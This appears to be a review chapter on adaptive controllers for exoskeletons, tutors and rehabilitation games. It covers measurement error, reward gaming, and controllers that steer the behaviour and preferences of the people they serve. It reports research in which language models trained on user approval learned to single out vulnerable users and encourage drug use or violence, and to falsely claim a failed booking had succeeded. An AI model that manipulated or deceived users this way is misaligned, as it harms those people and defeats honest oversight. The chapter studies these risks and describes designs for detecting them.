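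Shrinkage can also change which setting ranks first. Suppose one setting scores 12 points above average with a standard error of 5, and another scores 9 points above with a standard error of 2. If the true values have a standard deviation of 5, the corrected scores are 6.0 and 7.8 points above average, so the second setting is the better choice.

Random errors favour no particular setting, and measuring the winner again usually exposes them. Because a systematic error favours the same settings every time, repeating the measurement only makes people more confident in the wrong answer. A controller that learns to choose those settings can keep its inflated score indefinitely.

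### From breath to torque

An exoskeleton has to learn from one person, who tires while walking on a treadmill, whereas a tutor can collect thousands of answers. Many laboratories follow a method from *Human-in-the-loop optimization of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Zhang et al., 2017). In *Improving CMA-ES convergence speed, efficiency, and reliability in noisy robot optimization problems*, Martin and Collins (2026) credit that study with raising the field's largest reduction in the energy used in walking from 14% to 24%.

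*Comparing optimized exoskeleton assistance of the hip, knee, and ankle* used a similar procedure. Four numbers describe an ankle setting: the peak torque (turning force), when in the stride the peak comes, and how long the torque takes to rise and to fall. The wearer breathes through a mask that measures oxygen and carbon dioxide, and a standard equation converts the readings into watts per kilogram of body weight.

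Breathing lags behind the muscles and takes minutes to settle after each change of setting. To save time, the system allows two minutes and fits a curve that predicts where the reading would end up. In its simplest form, the curve is

reading at time t = final cost + (starting cost − final cost) × e^(−t/τ)

where τ (tau) sets how slowly the reading settles. Suppose τ is 40 seconds and the wearer moves from a setting that costs 4.0 watts per kilogram to one that costs 3.0. The plain average of the first two minutes would be 3.3, because it includes some of the old setting's cost. A good setting would lose marks for following a bad one. The fitted curve removes this error as long as τ is right for that person.

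CMA-ES, the search method from the knee-exoskeleton study, then chooses the next batch. A batch usually contains eight settings when there are four numbers to tune, and the algorithm moves the centre of its search towards a weighted average of the best four settings. This averaging gives one lucky reading less influence than it would have if the algorithm kept only the best setting.

The experimenters tested the optimised setting on a separate day, with 20-minute walks. They ran the conditions in one order and then in reverse, so that a steady drift, such as growing tiredness, would affect all of them about equally. Ankle assistance reduced energy use by 30% and whole-leg assistance by 50%, compared with walking in the frame while it applied no torque. The frame weighs 13.5 kilograms, so this comparison makes the savings look larger. Compared with walking without the frame, whole-leg assistance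 saved 33%. All four participants were co-authors of the study, but savings this large on fresh measurements are hard to attribute to lucky readings.

The same study also had a systematic error. Some participants wore a cloth mask under the breathing mask during the COVID-19 pandemic, which seemed to make their measured energy use too low. The experimenters left those sessions out of the average absolute figures but kept their percentage savings, since the cloth mask should have affected every condition in a session alike. A controller that could choose who wore a cloth mask could have earned reward by putting one on everybody.

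### How long to measure

Short trials let the search try more settings but make its ranking less accurate. Suppose two settings differ by 5 points and each reading has an error of 5 points. The readings will put them in the right order 76% of the time. If walking four times as long halves the error, the chance of a correct order rises to 92%. For settings only 2 points apart, the same extra walking raises it from 61% to 71%.

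Martin and Collins therefore let trial length vary. Their method predicts how much each setting's cost will differ from its nearest neighbour's, using the distance between the two settings and an estimate of how steeply cost changes in that region. It gives longer trials to settings that will be hard to tell apart. The search usually moves quickly at first, when the settings are very different, and slows down as it approaches the best one.

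In four simulated problems, this method reached a good answer 24% to 65% faster than ordinary CMA-ES with the best fixed trial length. Martin and Collins also ran it on an ankle exoskeleton, where it behaved as they expected, but the speed figures come from simulation. Better ranking makes a wrong choice less likely, but the winning setting still needs a fresh test before anyone reports its benefit.

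### The user's share of the improvement

Wearers also get better at using the device while the optimiser is searching, so a fall in their energy use may have little to do with the optimiser. *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance* (Poggensee and Collins, 2021) separated the two effects in 15 newcomers, who had a first test in ankle exoskeletons and then trained for five days. One group always trained with the same generic torque curve. A second group had an optimiser that continued its search from one day to the next, and a third had one that started again each day.

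The table shows the average energy saving compared with walking in the device without torque.

| | Generic curve | Customised curve |
|---|---|---|
| All groups, before training | 10% | – |
| Trained on the generic curve | 28% | – |
| Search continued from day to day | 31% | 39% |
| Search restarted each day | 18% | 12% |

The first group reached 28% without any optimisation. Without that comparison, a reader might credit the optimiser with the second group's whole rise from 10% to 39%. Poggensee and Collins attribute about half of the 39% to training and about a quarter to customisation. On average, participants needed 109 minutes of assisted walking to become expert, which is longer than most exoskeleton studies last.

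In the third group, the search ended each day with a customised curve, and at the end of the study that curve saved less energy than the generic one. With so few people, the difference may be due to chance. Poggensee and Collins had not assumed this curve would be the best, because a single day gave the search little time to settle. Without the separate test, an experimenter could easily have presented it as a personalised improvement.

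CMA-ES has some protection against attributing gains from the wearer's practice to better settings, because it compares settings within a batch, and a batch took only about 18 minutes in this study. A method that pools readings from the whole experiment could overrate later settings because the wearer has had more practice by then, unless it allows for the change over time.

### Energy, comfort and preference

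Low energy use does not guarantee the wearer's comfort. In the comparison of hip, knee and ankle assistance, the search often raised ankle torque to the experimenters' limit of 1 newton-metre per kilogram of body weight. When the device assisted several joints at once, participants found this torque too strong, so the experimenters lowered the limit to 0.8. The optimiser had no measure of comfort, so it could not have made that correction.

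In *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton* (Janwani, Lerner and colleagues, 2026), the wearer rates comfort on a tablet while a mask measures energy use. The system then looks for settings where neither measure can be improved without worsening the other. If one setting saves 20% of energy with a comfort rating of 3, and another saves 15% with a rating of 5, the system keeps both and the wearer can choose between them. It would drop a third setting that saves 12% with a rating of 4, because the second is better on both measures.

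With two noisy measurements, a setting can get onto the list through a lucky reading on either one. Janwani and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting a statistical model to each measurement and building the list from the models' estimates instead of the raw readings. For a single setting tested once, the shrinkage formula above gives the estimate. With more data, the estimate also draws on results for similar settings. In separate validation trials, the order of the listed settings largely matched the models' predictions.

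Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, left energy use out of the search for settings. Wearers of a hip exoskeleton tried two settings at a time and chose the one they preferred. After 20 rounds, the resulting settings reduced energy use by 14.5% to 15.4% compared with unassisted walking. This is good evidence of a real benefit, because a search that did not use energy readings could not have selected settings for errors in them.

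Other validation results are less clear. *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy*, a study of older adults, found that optimised assistance reduced energy use by an average of 19.2% compared with wearing the device without torque. Individual results ranged from a 40.6% reduction to a 5.5% increase. Compared with walking in normal shoes, the average reduction was 12.7% and not statistically significant (p = 0.28). The assistance clearly helped people who were already wearing the device, but the study does not show that wearing it saves energy compared with normal shoes.

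### When other muscles take the load

Because breath measurements are slow, designers have looked for faster substitutes. Electrodes on the skin can record a muscle's electrical activity almost immediately, but they cover only a few muscles, whereas breath measurements reflect the energy use of the whole body.

In an invented example, walking uses 100 units of energy, 40 in muscles with electrodes and 60 in the rest. Setting A saves 10 units in the recorded muscles and changes nothing else. Setting B saves 20 units in the recorded muscles but adds 25 elsewhere, because the wearer has to brace against the device. A lowers the total to 90 and B raises it to 105, but B looks twice as good on the electrodes (a 50% reduction against 25%).

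Forces at the joint can be even more misleading. Shafer, Philius and colleagues (2021), in *Neuromechanics and Energetics of Walking With an Ankle Exoskeleton*, tested eight powered settings on nine young adults. The exoskeleton took over part of the ankle's work, and the wearers' own muscles produced less turning force. Yet none of the settings changed the wearers' energy use. A controller rewarded for reducing the load on the ankle could have scored well without saving the wearer any energy.

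Changes in the summed activity of the ankle muscles did correlate with changes in energy use, and Shafer and colleagues suggest muscle activity as a target for future controllers. But they found the correlation in a post hoc analysis, using settings that were not chosen to reduce muscle activity. As with the tutor whose teacher seldom gave hints, a correlation found under ordinary conditions may not hold once a controller optimises the signal.

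Load sometimes moves to other muscles. Poggensee and Collins (2024), in *Lower limb biomechanics of fully trained exoskeleton users reveal complex mechanisms*, found that strong ankle assistance reduced activity in the calf but increased it in muscles at joints the device did not assist. Whole-body energy use still fell, but they recommend studying the effect over longer periods to prevent overuse injuries. Breath measurements would not reveal this risk because they measure the body's total energy use, not the work done by each muscle.

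Assisting one joint can also benefit others. In the comparison of hip, knee and ankle assistance, ankle assistance alone reduced activity in the gluteus maximus, a muscle at the hip. Designers therefore need another measurement to tell whether lower activity in the recorded muscles reflects a real reduction in effort.

A small experiment from November 2026 shows both load shifting and the gap between muscle activity and comfort. In *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had language models write control programs for an elbow exoskeleton, meant to reduce activity in the biceps and triceps. The models could revise their programs after receiving the muscle readings and the wearer's comments.

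When the wearer carried a 17.5-kilogram bag of water, the first programs from two of the models, DeepSeek and GLM, lowered activity in both biceps but raised it in the right triceps. If Ma and colleagues had recorded only the biceps, both programs would have looked successful. The researchers did not record the back, legs or shoulders, which also work hard when someone lifts a heavy bag from the floor.

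In dumbbell curls, the first program from GPT-6 Astra reduced biceps activity by 33.0% and triceps activity by 39.2%, but the wearer found the assistance abrupt and had difficulty lowering the arm. Given this feedback, the model wrote a gentler version, which reduced activity by 32.7% and 20.6% and satisfied the wearer. A search that used only muscle readings would have kept the first program. The experiment had one participant, and some of the differences in muscle readings may be variation between trials, but the complaints are harder to explain that way.

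### Errors in a simulated person

Simulated users avoid slow measurements and volunteer fatigue. A controller can train on them for as long as its designers like, but it will also learn from any errors in the simulation. For instance, Xu and Zhang's simulated student could not make a mistake by hurrying.

Luis, Gutierrez-Farewik and Afschrift (2026), in *Why inverse simulations overestimate optimal ankle exoskeleton assistance*, traced one such error to a probable cause. An inverse simulation starts with a recorded movement and works out which muscle forces could have produced it. Many combinations fit, so the program chooses the one that takes the least effort. Luis and colleagues used recordings of eight people walking without an exoskeleton and added a simulated one that supplied anywhere from none to all of the turning force at the ankle.

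The simulated walkers used the least energy when the device supplied about 80% of that force. In earlier simulations, the best peak torque was 1.1 to 1.2 newton-metres per kilogram, but in experiments with people it was 0.6 to 0.8.

At high levels of assistance, the simulation almost switches off the soleus, a calf muscle that uses a lot of energy in walking. But the soleus provides about 55% of the ankle's stiffness, which helps a walker stay upright after a stumble. Greater assistance reduced the simulated walkers' ankle stiffness by up to 55%. They weren't penalised for this, because they never stumble and the formula for effort doesn't include stiffness. Real wearers keep the muscle partly active. Luis and colleagues cite an optimisation experiment in which the muscle's peak activity fell by 45%.

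More simulated walking would not correct an error like this. A controller trained on these walkers would probably learn to push too hard, and its score would improve as it did so. This is an inference, since Luis and colleagues did not train a controller on the simulation. Their explanation also needs testing, because nobody has yet measured how ankle stiffness changes in people as assistance increases.

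Part of the gap may come from the experiments instead. In Poggensee and Collins's 2021 study, the best peak torque averaged 0.68 after 20 batches and was still rising. A curve fitted to the data levelled off at 1.02, which would have taken about 32 hours of optimisation to reach. People with that much practice might benefit from more torque than laboratory volunteers usually accept.

One possible remedy is to fit simulated people more closely to real ones. *Exo-plore* (2026) trains simulated walkers with a reward for using little energy and avoiding resistance between the body and the device. It tunes this reward until the walkers respond to different speeds and levels of hip assistance as people did in experiments. This should make the simulation more reliable within the range of those experiments, but a search beyond that range would again depend on the model's assumptions.

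Simulated users can also game their own rewards. In *What Makes a Model Breathe?*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated arm to press coloured buttons, using many different reward formulas. When the formula rewarded closeness to the button and low effort but gave no bonus for pressing it, the arm hit the buttons from the side without pressing them properly. Someone who used this arm to test a control panel might blame the panel for a failure caused by the reward formula.

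### Policies that work only on their own model

Teaching has a similar problem. Designers often fit a model of student learning to old records, use the model to find a teaching policy, and then estimate the policy's benefit by running it on the same model. The model's mistakes then influence which policy is chosen and inflate its estimated benefit.

Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, describe a case of this. A tutoring policy looked better than the alternatives under the student model that had produced it, but it was not better with real students. They propose testing every policy on several student models and showing the results in a grid with a row for each policy and a column for each model. If a new policy scores 75 on its own model, where the old one scores 60, but the two score about the same on every other model, the new policy's advantage probably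 comes from a quirk of the first model.

A policy that scores best under every simulated-user model is more promising, though the models may share a mistake. For example, if none of them includes forgetting, a policy that rushes through the material may score well under all of them.

Another approach estimates a policy's results from old records, without a simulated student. Suppose an earlier version of a game made five random choices between two activities. A new policy that makes specific choices will match about one record in 32. Analysts can give those matching records more weight to estimate how the new policy would have done. The estimate has no systematic bias if the records are accurate and the earlier choices were random, but it is noisy because it relies on a small share of the data. If designers compare many policies this way and pick the one with the highest estimate, they face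 the same problem as with the ten hints.

Mandel, Liu and colleagues, in *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, used an unbiased method to choose policies for ordering the concepts in an educational game, then tested the best ones on 2,000 new students. The learned adaptive policy improved their reward by 32%, significantly more than a random or expert-designed order. Because the policy was tested on new students, the gain was not a lucky estimate or the result of a flaw in a simulated student. However, the reward measured achievement in the game, so the trial did not test how much the students would remember outside it.

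## Controllers that change how the person behaves

In what engineers call co-adaptation, real people adjust to a controller while it adjusts to them, whereas a simulated student reacts only in the ways its designers built in. Players exploit co-adaptation when they lose on purpose to get an easier level. A controller can exploit it too, by steering the person towards whatever behavior earns the controller the most reward.

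### A game with a hidden partner

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, studied this in three online experiments with 20 people each. A participant moved a cursor left or right to keep a black bar on the screen as short as possible. The cursor's position was a number h, from −1 at the left edge of the window to 1 at the right. A machine chose a second number, m, which the participant never saw. The height of the bar depended on both numbers:

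person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

The machine tried to reduce a different cost:

machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

The person's cost falls to its minimum of zero when h is 0.1 and m is 0.7, while the machine's cost is lowest when both are 0. Chasnov and colleagues chose the formulas so that these optimal values would differ. The experiments therefore show what a machine can achieve when its aim conflicts with the person's, but they don't measure how often real devices have such an aim.

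Game theory offers several predictions of where such a contest will end. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can lower its cost by changing only its own number. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side, the leader, chooses its number first, knowing how the other, the follower, will respond. In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a rule instead of a number, like a parent who promises to match whatever a child saves, and the follower does the best it can under that rule. The table gives the costs calculated from the two formulas.

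| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg, person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side predicts the other's responses correctly | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg, machine leads | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the machine adjusted only its number, moving m some fraction of the way towards h sixty times a second. At the slowest of seven speeds the fraction was zero, so m stayed at −0.2, and the person's best reply was also −0.2. At the fastest speed the machine copied the cursor, so moving the cursor changed both numbers together, and the bar was lowest at 0.2. Participants' average positions did not differ significantly from the Nash prediction at the slowest speed (P = 0.20) or from the Stackelberg prediction at the fastest (P = 0.49). *Effect of Adaptation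 Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) reports the same shift with five speeds. The faster machine was better for the person, who could in effect lead it.

In the second experiment, the machine also measured how people responded to it. It set m to a multiple of h in one trial, added a small constant in the next, and compared the person's positions in the two trials. When the multiple is 1, someone playing well lowers h by 0.2 for every increase of 1 in m. The machine then switched to the multiple that would be best if this response stayed the same, about 1.17. But people respond differently to a new rule, so the machine had to measure again, and it went through ten rounds of measuring and switching. Participants moved most of the way to the outcome in the third row of the table, where the machine's cost is more than double its starting value, so learning to predict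 the person did not by itself give the machine an advantage.

### Steering someone who makes no mistakes

The third experiment did give the machine an advantage, because it judged each rule by the result once the person had adjusted to it. Suppose the machine's rule is m = L × h, where L is the slope of its response. Substituting this into the person's cost gives

person's cost = (½ − L/3 + 7L²/30)h² + (2/15 − 22L/75)h + 12/125

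When L is 1, the middle term is −0.16h, so a small move to the right shortens the bar. The machine can remove that term by setting L to 5/11. The person's cost is then about 0.397h² + 0.096, and the bar gets taller whichever way the cursor moves from the centre, so the person's best choice is to stay at 0. The machine's rule then sets m to 0 as well, which is the machine's target.

The machine did not know the person's cost function. It ran trials in pairs with slightly different slopes, compared its own cost in the two, and moved the slope in the direction that reduced that cost. By the formulas, the first step takes the slope from 1 to about 0.88. The next table shows the slope as it falls, assuming the person always finds the lowest bar.

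| Slope L | Person's best h | Machine's m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.089 | 0.009 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.095 | 0.002 |
| 5/11 | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The person's cost rises by 20%, even though they make the best available choice at every stage. Trying harder would not help, because the machine has changed which choice is best.

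After ten rounds, participants' average position did not differ significantly from the machine's optimum, but the difference was close to significant (P = 0.07), and the slope was still slightly above 5/11. Chasnov and colleagues got similar results when they changed the starting slope, the machine's preferred point and the shape of the cost functions. In all of these tasks, participants moved a cursor for less than a minute at a time, so the results are weak evidence about people who use a device for months. But the third experiment is the closest of the three to a learned controller in a training system, because reinforcement learning also searches for a rule based on the results it produces.

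Controllers can also use the same mathematics to benefit the user. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025) presents an algorithm that brings a repeated game of this kind to the person's optimum instead. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a robot that assists wrist movements estimates what its user is trying to minimise. This estimate settled within about 20 seconds for a typical participant, so people and physical devices can adapt to each other quickly.

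Some interfaces have to change people's behavior to be of any use. Christie and Losey (2023), in *LIMIT*, describe one that guides a person to a lost phone with lights. It starts without a fixed code and learns which lights to show by making the person's movements depend as strongly as possible on where the phone is. The quantity it tries to raise is

uncertainty about the person's movement − uncertainty that remains once the phone's location is known

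If the phone is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the measure is 1 bit whether the person always walks to the correct side or always walks to the wrong one. Good and bad guidance can therefore score the same, but the person can tell them apart and will stop following lights that lead away from the phone. In an online test with 37 people, users searched more accurately with the learned signals and found them more helpful. Their own interest in finding the phone made up for the gap in the measure, but the same sort of self-interest gave no protection in the cursor game.

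### Opponents trained on imitation people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) steered people in richer tasks than the cursor game, which had only two numbers. They first trained a neural network to imitate the choices that people had made in an ordinary version of each task (between 232 and 770 people, depending on the task). They then trained a reinforcement learning controller, which they call the adversary, only against this network before testing it on new human participants.

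In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It had to allot exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, and it received its own reward whenever the person picked the target square. It used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that square, since uncollected rewards still counted towards the 25. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time, against the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The imitation network chose it 76.4% of the time, so the adversary was only slightly less effective on real people.

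In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and not press it when they saw a rare one, which made up a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary could choose only the order of the symbols, without seeing anyone's responses. It placed more of the rare symbols late in the task, when people were more likely to make mistakes. Participants made 11.7 errors on average, 23% more than the average of 9.5 when the order was random.

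The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, the participant received 20 units and could send some to the adversary. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary rewarded for its own earnings made large repayments at first, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than one that repaid at random. When Dezfouli and colleagues instead rewarded an adversary for equal earnings, it learned to repay enough to keep investment up and significantly narrowed the gap between the players. For example, a participant who invested 10 units would get back roughly a third of the resulting 30, leaving both players with about 20.

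Dezfouli and colleagues trained the adversary to steer choices, so this was not gaming in the usual sense. Their results do weaken the common reassurance that a controller trained on simulated users will fail to influence real ones, although errors in a simulation can mislead the controller in other ways. The adversary also had to learn from human data, since one trained on a standard learning algorithm steered the model that imitated people to the target only 58.1% of the time.

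People differ in how easily they can be steered. *Attractor Inversion* fitted very small neural networks to behavior in the square-choosing and key-pressing tasks, and classed 36% of participants as resistant. In the square-choosing task, the adversary changed the preference people settled into after unrewarded choices, but there was no significant change in how they responded to rewards (p = 0.396). A person's behavior before any steering predicted how susceptible they would be (r = −0.60). A controller with access to records of that behavior could in principle use them to pick its targets.

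### Why changing the user can pay

Most designers do not reward a controller for steering people, but an ordinary performance measure can still create an incentive to do so. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) give the example of a news feed judged by how well it predicts clicks. The feed can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict. They call an incentive hidden when the learner behaves as if it did not exist, and warn that a small change in the training method can lead the learner to act on it.

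In a deliberately simple test of this, a program predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. Zero is the best prediction for both, but if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will not vary on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the average loss on the current step and removes the variance of the first number on the next. If that variance is 1, the program lowers its average loss by about 0.75 per step by making a worse prediction of the second number.

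Krueger and colleagues tested whether a learning algorithm would make its own future task easier. An ordinary algorithm passed because it reduced only its current error. They then trained several copies side by side, periodically replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This outer loop compared copies after many steps, so it could favor those that had made their later tasks easier. Failure rates became high in some settings, even though the loss was defined the same way. In a simulated news feed, the same outer loop made users' interests drift sooner, faster and further.

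A company has an outer loop of this kind if it runs several versions of an exercise game for a month and keeps the one with the best scores. Shortening each version's planning horizon would not necessarily hide the incentive, because the monthly comparison covers a longer period than that horizon.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse the incentive when a controller does plan over many steps. In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. As he is now, Bob rates the first such item at −100. It turns him into a believer, and from then on he rates every further item at +100. If leaving him alone earns 0, the total after N items is

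−100 + 100 × (N − 1)

This plan's net reward is zero at two items and positive from the third. If later rewards are discounted by a factor of γ per step, the net reward over a long run is still positive when γ is above 0.5.

A more general proof covers cases where a person has two possible states of mind and cannot go back after changing. If the average reward per step is higher after the change, a controller that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. The initial loss of reward only affects how far ahead it has to plan. A change that loses 100 units of reward and then gains 1 per step makes up the loss after about 100 steps, which an app with daily users might reach in an afternoon.

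The size of the effect depends on whether the score uses the preferences users started with or the ones they acquired while using the system. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compares two recommenders on simulated users. The unrestricted recommender scored 7.49 by the acquired preferences but −0.08 by the initial ones. The other, trained with a penalty for shifting preferences, scored 5.28 and 6.21 on the same two measures. A company that measured only current satisfaction would choose the unrestricted recommender.

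A tutor or rehabilitation game rewarded for user ratings could, in principle, raise its ratings by lowering what people expect of themselves. A walking app, for instance, could persuade a user that 500 steps is a good day. No published study seems to report a training system that has learned to do this.

### Two users in a hundred

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models would learn to manipulate users when the only reward was approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

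In one setting, users discussed personal problems with the model as they might with a therapist. Some wanted encouragement to use drugs or commit violence, and rated the model highly when it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions implied that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted in versions without that implication.

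A made-up example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose that sound advice pleases 90% of ordinary users and 20% of vulnerable users, while harmful encouragement pleases 10% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable users.

| What the model does | Overall approval with 2% vulnerable users |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 88.6% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable | 90.0% |

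A model that could not tell users apart would learn to give sound advice, because encouraging everyone would greatly lower its score. Telling them apart lets a model gain 1.4 points by harming a few. Adaptive systems are designed to make such distinctions, and the personal records that let a controller tailor its help to a patient would also let it find the patients whose high ratings are easiest to get.

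Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing examples of safe behavior into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of it, but improved the model's results on standard safety tests. Filtering out conversations that another language model judged harmful worked better in some settings and backfired in others. In one setting, a travel-booking tool failed without the user being able to see it. The model trained without the filter learned to say that the booking had gone through, while the one trained with the filter stopped lying and instead began to talk users out of the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch.

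Williams and colleagues simulated all of the feedback, and they describe one of their settings as unrealistic. Testing on real users would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human ratings learned to persuade real evaluators that wrong answers were right, though this is milder than encouraging drug use.

### Help or manipulation

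Teaching and therapy also change what people do and want. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm, which makes its own predictions false because drivers hear it and brake. The alarm is meant to change their behavior. A ban on influencing users would therefore exclude most useful training systems, so designers need another way to separate help from manipulation.

Good intentions stated in a model's reasoning are a poor guide to whether its advice is harmful. When Williams and colleagues let their trained models write out their reasoning before answering, the reasoning nearly always presented harmful advice as good for the user.

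Two hypothetical programs treat a stroke patient who has given up on a weak arm and wants only to manage with the other one. One encourages the patient to practise until the weak arm is useful again, while the other persuades the patient that the arm does not matter. Both leave the patient content and receive excellent ratings.

Judging the programs by the patient's initial wishes would favor the second, since the patient never asked to recover use of the arm. Carroll and colleagues call this problem lock-in. Their example is a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought because the user approved of them at the start. Following someone's initial wishes can still change the person. In another example, which they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate being one. A system that served only his original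 ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

Asking the patient to judge the result afterward avoids lock-in. The first program passes this test because the patient is glad to have the arm back, but the second also passes because it has persuaded the patient not to miss the arm. Bob the conspiracy theorist would also endorse what happened to him. In Carroll and colleagues' view, relying on the final judgement gives a system even more freedom to influence people than adding up their reactions along the way, because it ignores the earlier self's objections.

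Medicine usually relies on informed consent. A patient who knows what a program will try to change, and agrees to it, has less reason to complain of manipulation than one who finds out afterwards. Requiring such consent would exclude secret steering like that of Dezfouli's adversary from ordinary products. But designers can only describe what they know, and a learned controller may find its most effective tactic after the patient has signed. A general statement such as "the program will adapt to improve your results" covers both of the invented programs equally well. Knowing about an influence also does not always weaken it. Xu and Zhang's students hurried even though they knew that the progress bar carried no penalty.

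Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test, which a policy passes only if every version of the person, including those the person might have become, would rate it at least as highly as having no system at all. The test blocks the conversion of Bob, but any one version can veto a policy, so the useful arm program also fails if the patient at the start values rest above everything. They compare eight objectives and find that each either risks bad influence or is too cautious to be practical.

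Another possible test is the means of persuasion. Krueger and colleagues do not object to preference changes caused by good arguments or evidence. A program that shows the patient a recording of last month's movements offers evidence, but one that conceals the chance of recovery does not. This test works fairly well for chatbots, whose statements can be true or false. It is harder to apply to an exoskeleton's torque or a game's time limit, which change behavior without any statement to the user.

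A test of arm function would immediately distinguish the two programs, but only because someone, possibly not the patient, had already decided that using the arm matters more than being content without it.

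## Detecting a gain that exists only in the measure

A test of arm function can distinguish good treatment from bad because the program that treats the patient does not influence the test. Several experimental designs rely on the same independence to check whether a higher score reflects a real gain. Each design misses some kinds of false gain, so most studies need more than one.

### Probe trials

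The finger-training robot used probe trials to measure effort, and a tutor could measure skill in much the same way. One question in ten might come from a separate bank, at a fixed difficulty, with the hints switched off. The software should place these questions at random, because a controller that chose the timing could save them for when the pupil was fresh. The first few should come before the controller begins to act, so that it cannot lower the pupil's starting score.

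Suppose a tutoring program reports that success in ordinary practice rose from 70% to 85% over a term, while success on probes stayed at 60%. The Rasch model, which the exercise-selection study used, turns these rates into distances between a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty:

ability − difficulty = ln(success rate / failure rate)

This gives 0.41 for 60%, 0.85 for 70% and 1.73 for 85%. Counting any help as lower difficulty, practice questions were therefore 0.44 units easier than probes at the start of the term and 1.33 units easier by the end. The pupils' unaided ability had not changed, but the controller was reducing the difficulty of practice by about three times as much as before.

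If the controller had left its settings alone and the pupils had improved enough to reach 85% in practice, they would also have done better on the probes:

| | Start of term | End of term |
|---|---|---|
| Success in practice | 70% | 85% |
| Success on probes, as observed | 60% | 60% |
| Success on probes, if the gain were real | 60% | 78% |

A flat line is weak evidence against a real gain unless there are enough probe answers. With 100 answers at each end of the term, the margin of error on the change is about 14 percentage points either way, so a flat line rules out a gain of 18 points but not one of 10. With ten answers at each end, the margin is 43 points, so designers would have to pool answers from many pupils.

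Probes are good at detecting gains that come from easier tasks or extra help. They do not reveal harms such as anxiety, or a faulty sensor that misreads practice and probes alike. They can also miss real progress. A patient who cannot lift an arm unaided will fail every probe while slowly getting stronger, and a pupil who is used to hints may not try a question that has none. Probes at several fixed levels would help detect the patient's progress, but probably not the pupil's.

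### Tests after a delay and on new tasks

A probe during a session still measures only that day's performance. A delayed test repeats the measurement after days or weeks without practice, which shows whether the gain has lasted. A transfer test uses tasks that never appeared in training. In the speech-therapy trial, for example, listeners rated words the children had not practised.

Transfer tests are the best way to detect behavior that works only in one system. For example, the question writers for a reading game may tend to make the right answer the longest. Pupils who notice this will do well in practice and equally well on probes from the same question bank. Asking them to explain a new text in their own words would show that they had learned to pick the longest answer rather than to read better.

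Different results on the two kinds of test can show what pupils have learned. If their scores on practised questions rise from 50% to 75% after a month's delay but stay at 50% on new ones, they have remembered the answers without learning the method. Whether this gain is empty depends on the goal, since remembering answers would be fine for vocabulary but poor for algebra.

Neither test measures what was sacrificed for the gain, and both leave out people who quit before taking them. They are also slow, and in the weeks before a delayed test, pupils have other lessons and patients recover on their own, so the controller may have contributed nothing to a better result.

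### Outcomes kept out of the reward

When a controller raises its score by sacrificing something else, measurements of what it sacrificed will show the loss. Xu and Zhang rewarded only speed, but they also recorded accuracy and anxiety. Studies of training systems should also record dropout, and check it first, because it can distort every other comparison.

Researchers often report that an outcome showed no significant change, which may reassure readers more than it should. Suppose 90% of 400 answers are correct under each of two conditions. The margin of error on the difference is about 4 points, so true accuracy under the new controller might be 86%, which would mean 40% more mistakes. It is better to decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. Ruling out a loss of more than 2 points would take roughly 1,700 answers per condition.

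Recording more outcomes catches more kinds of harm, though not those nobody anticipated, and it also produces more false alarms. With ten unrelated outcomes and the usual 5% significance threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to change when nothing has.

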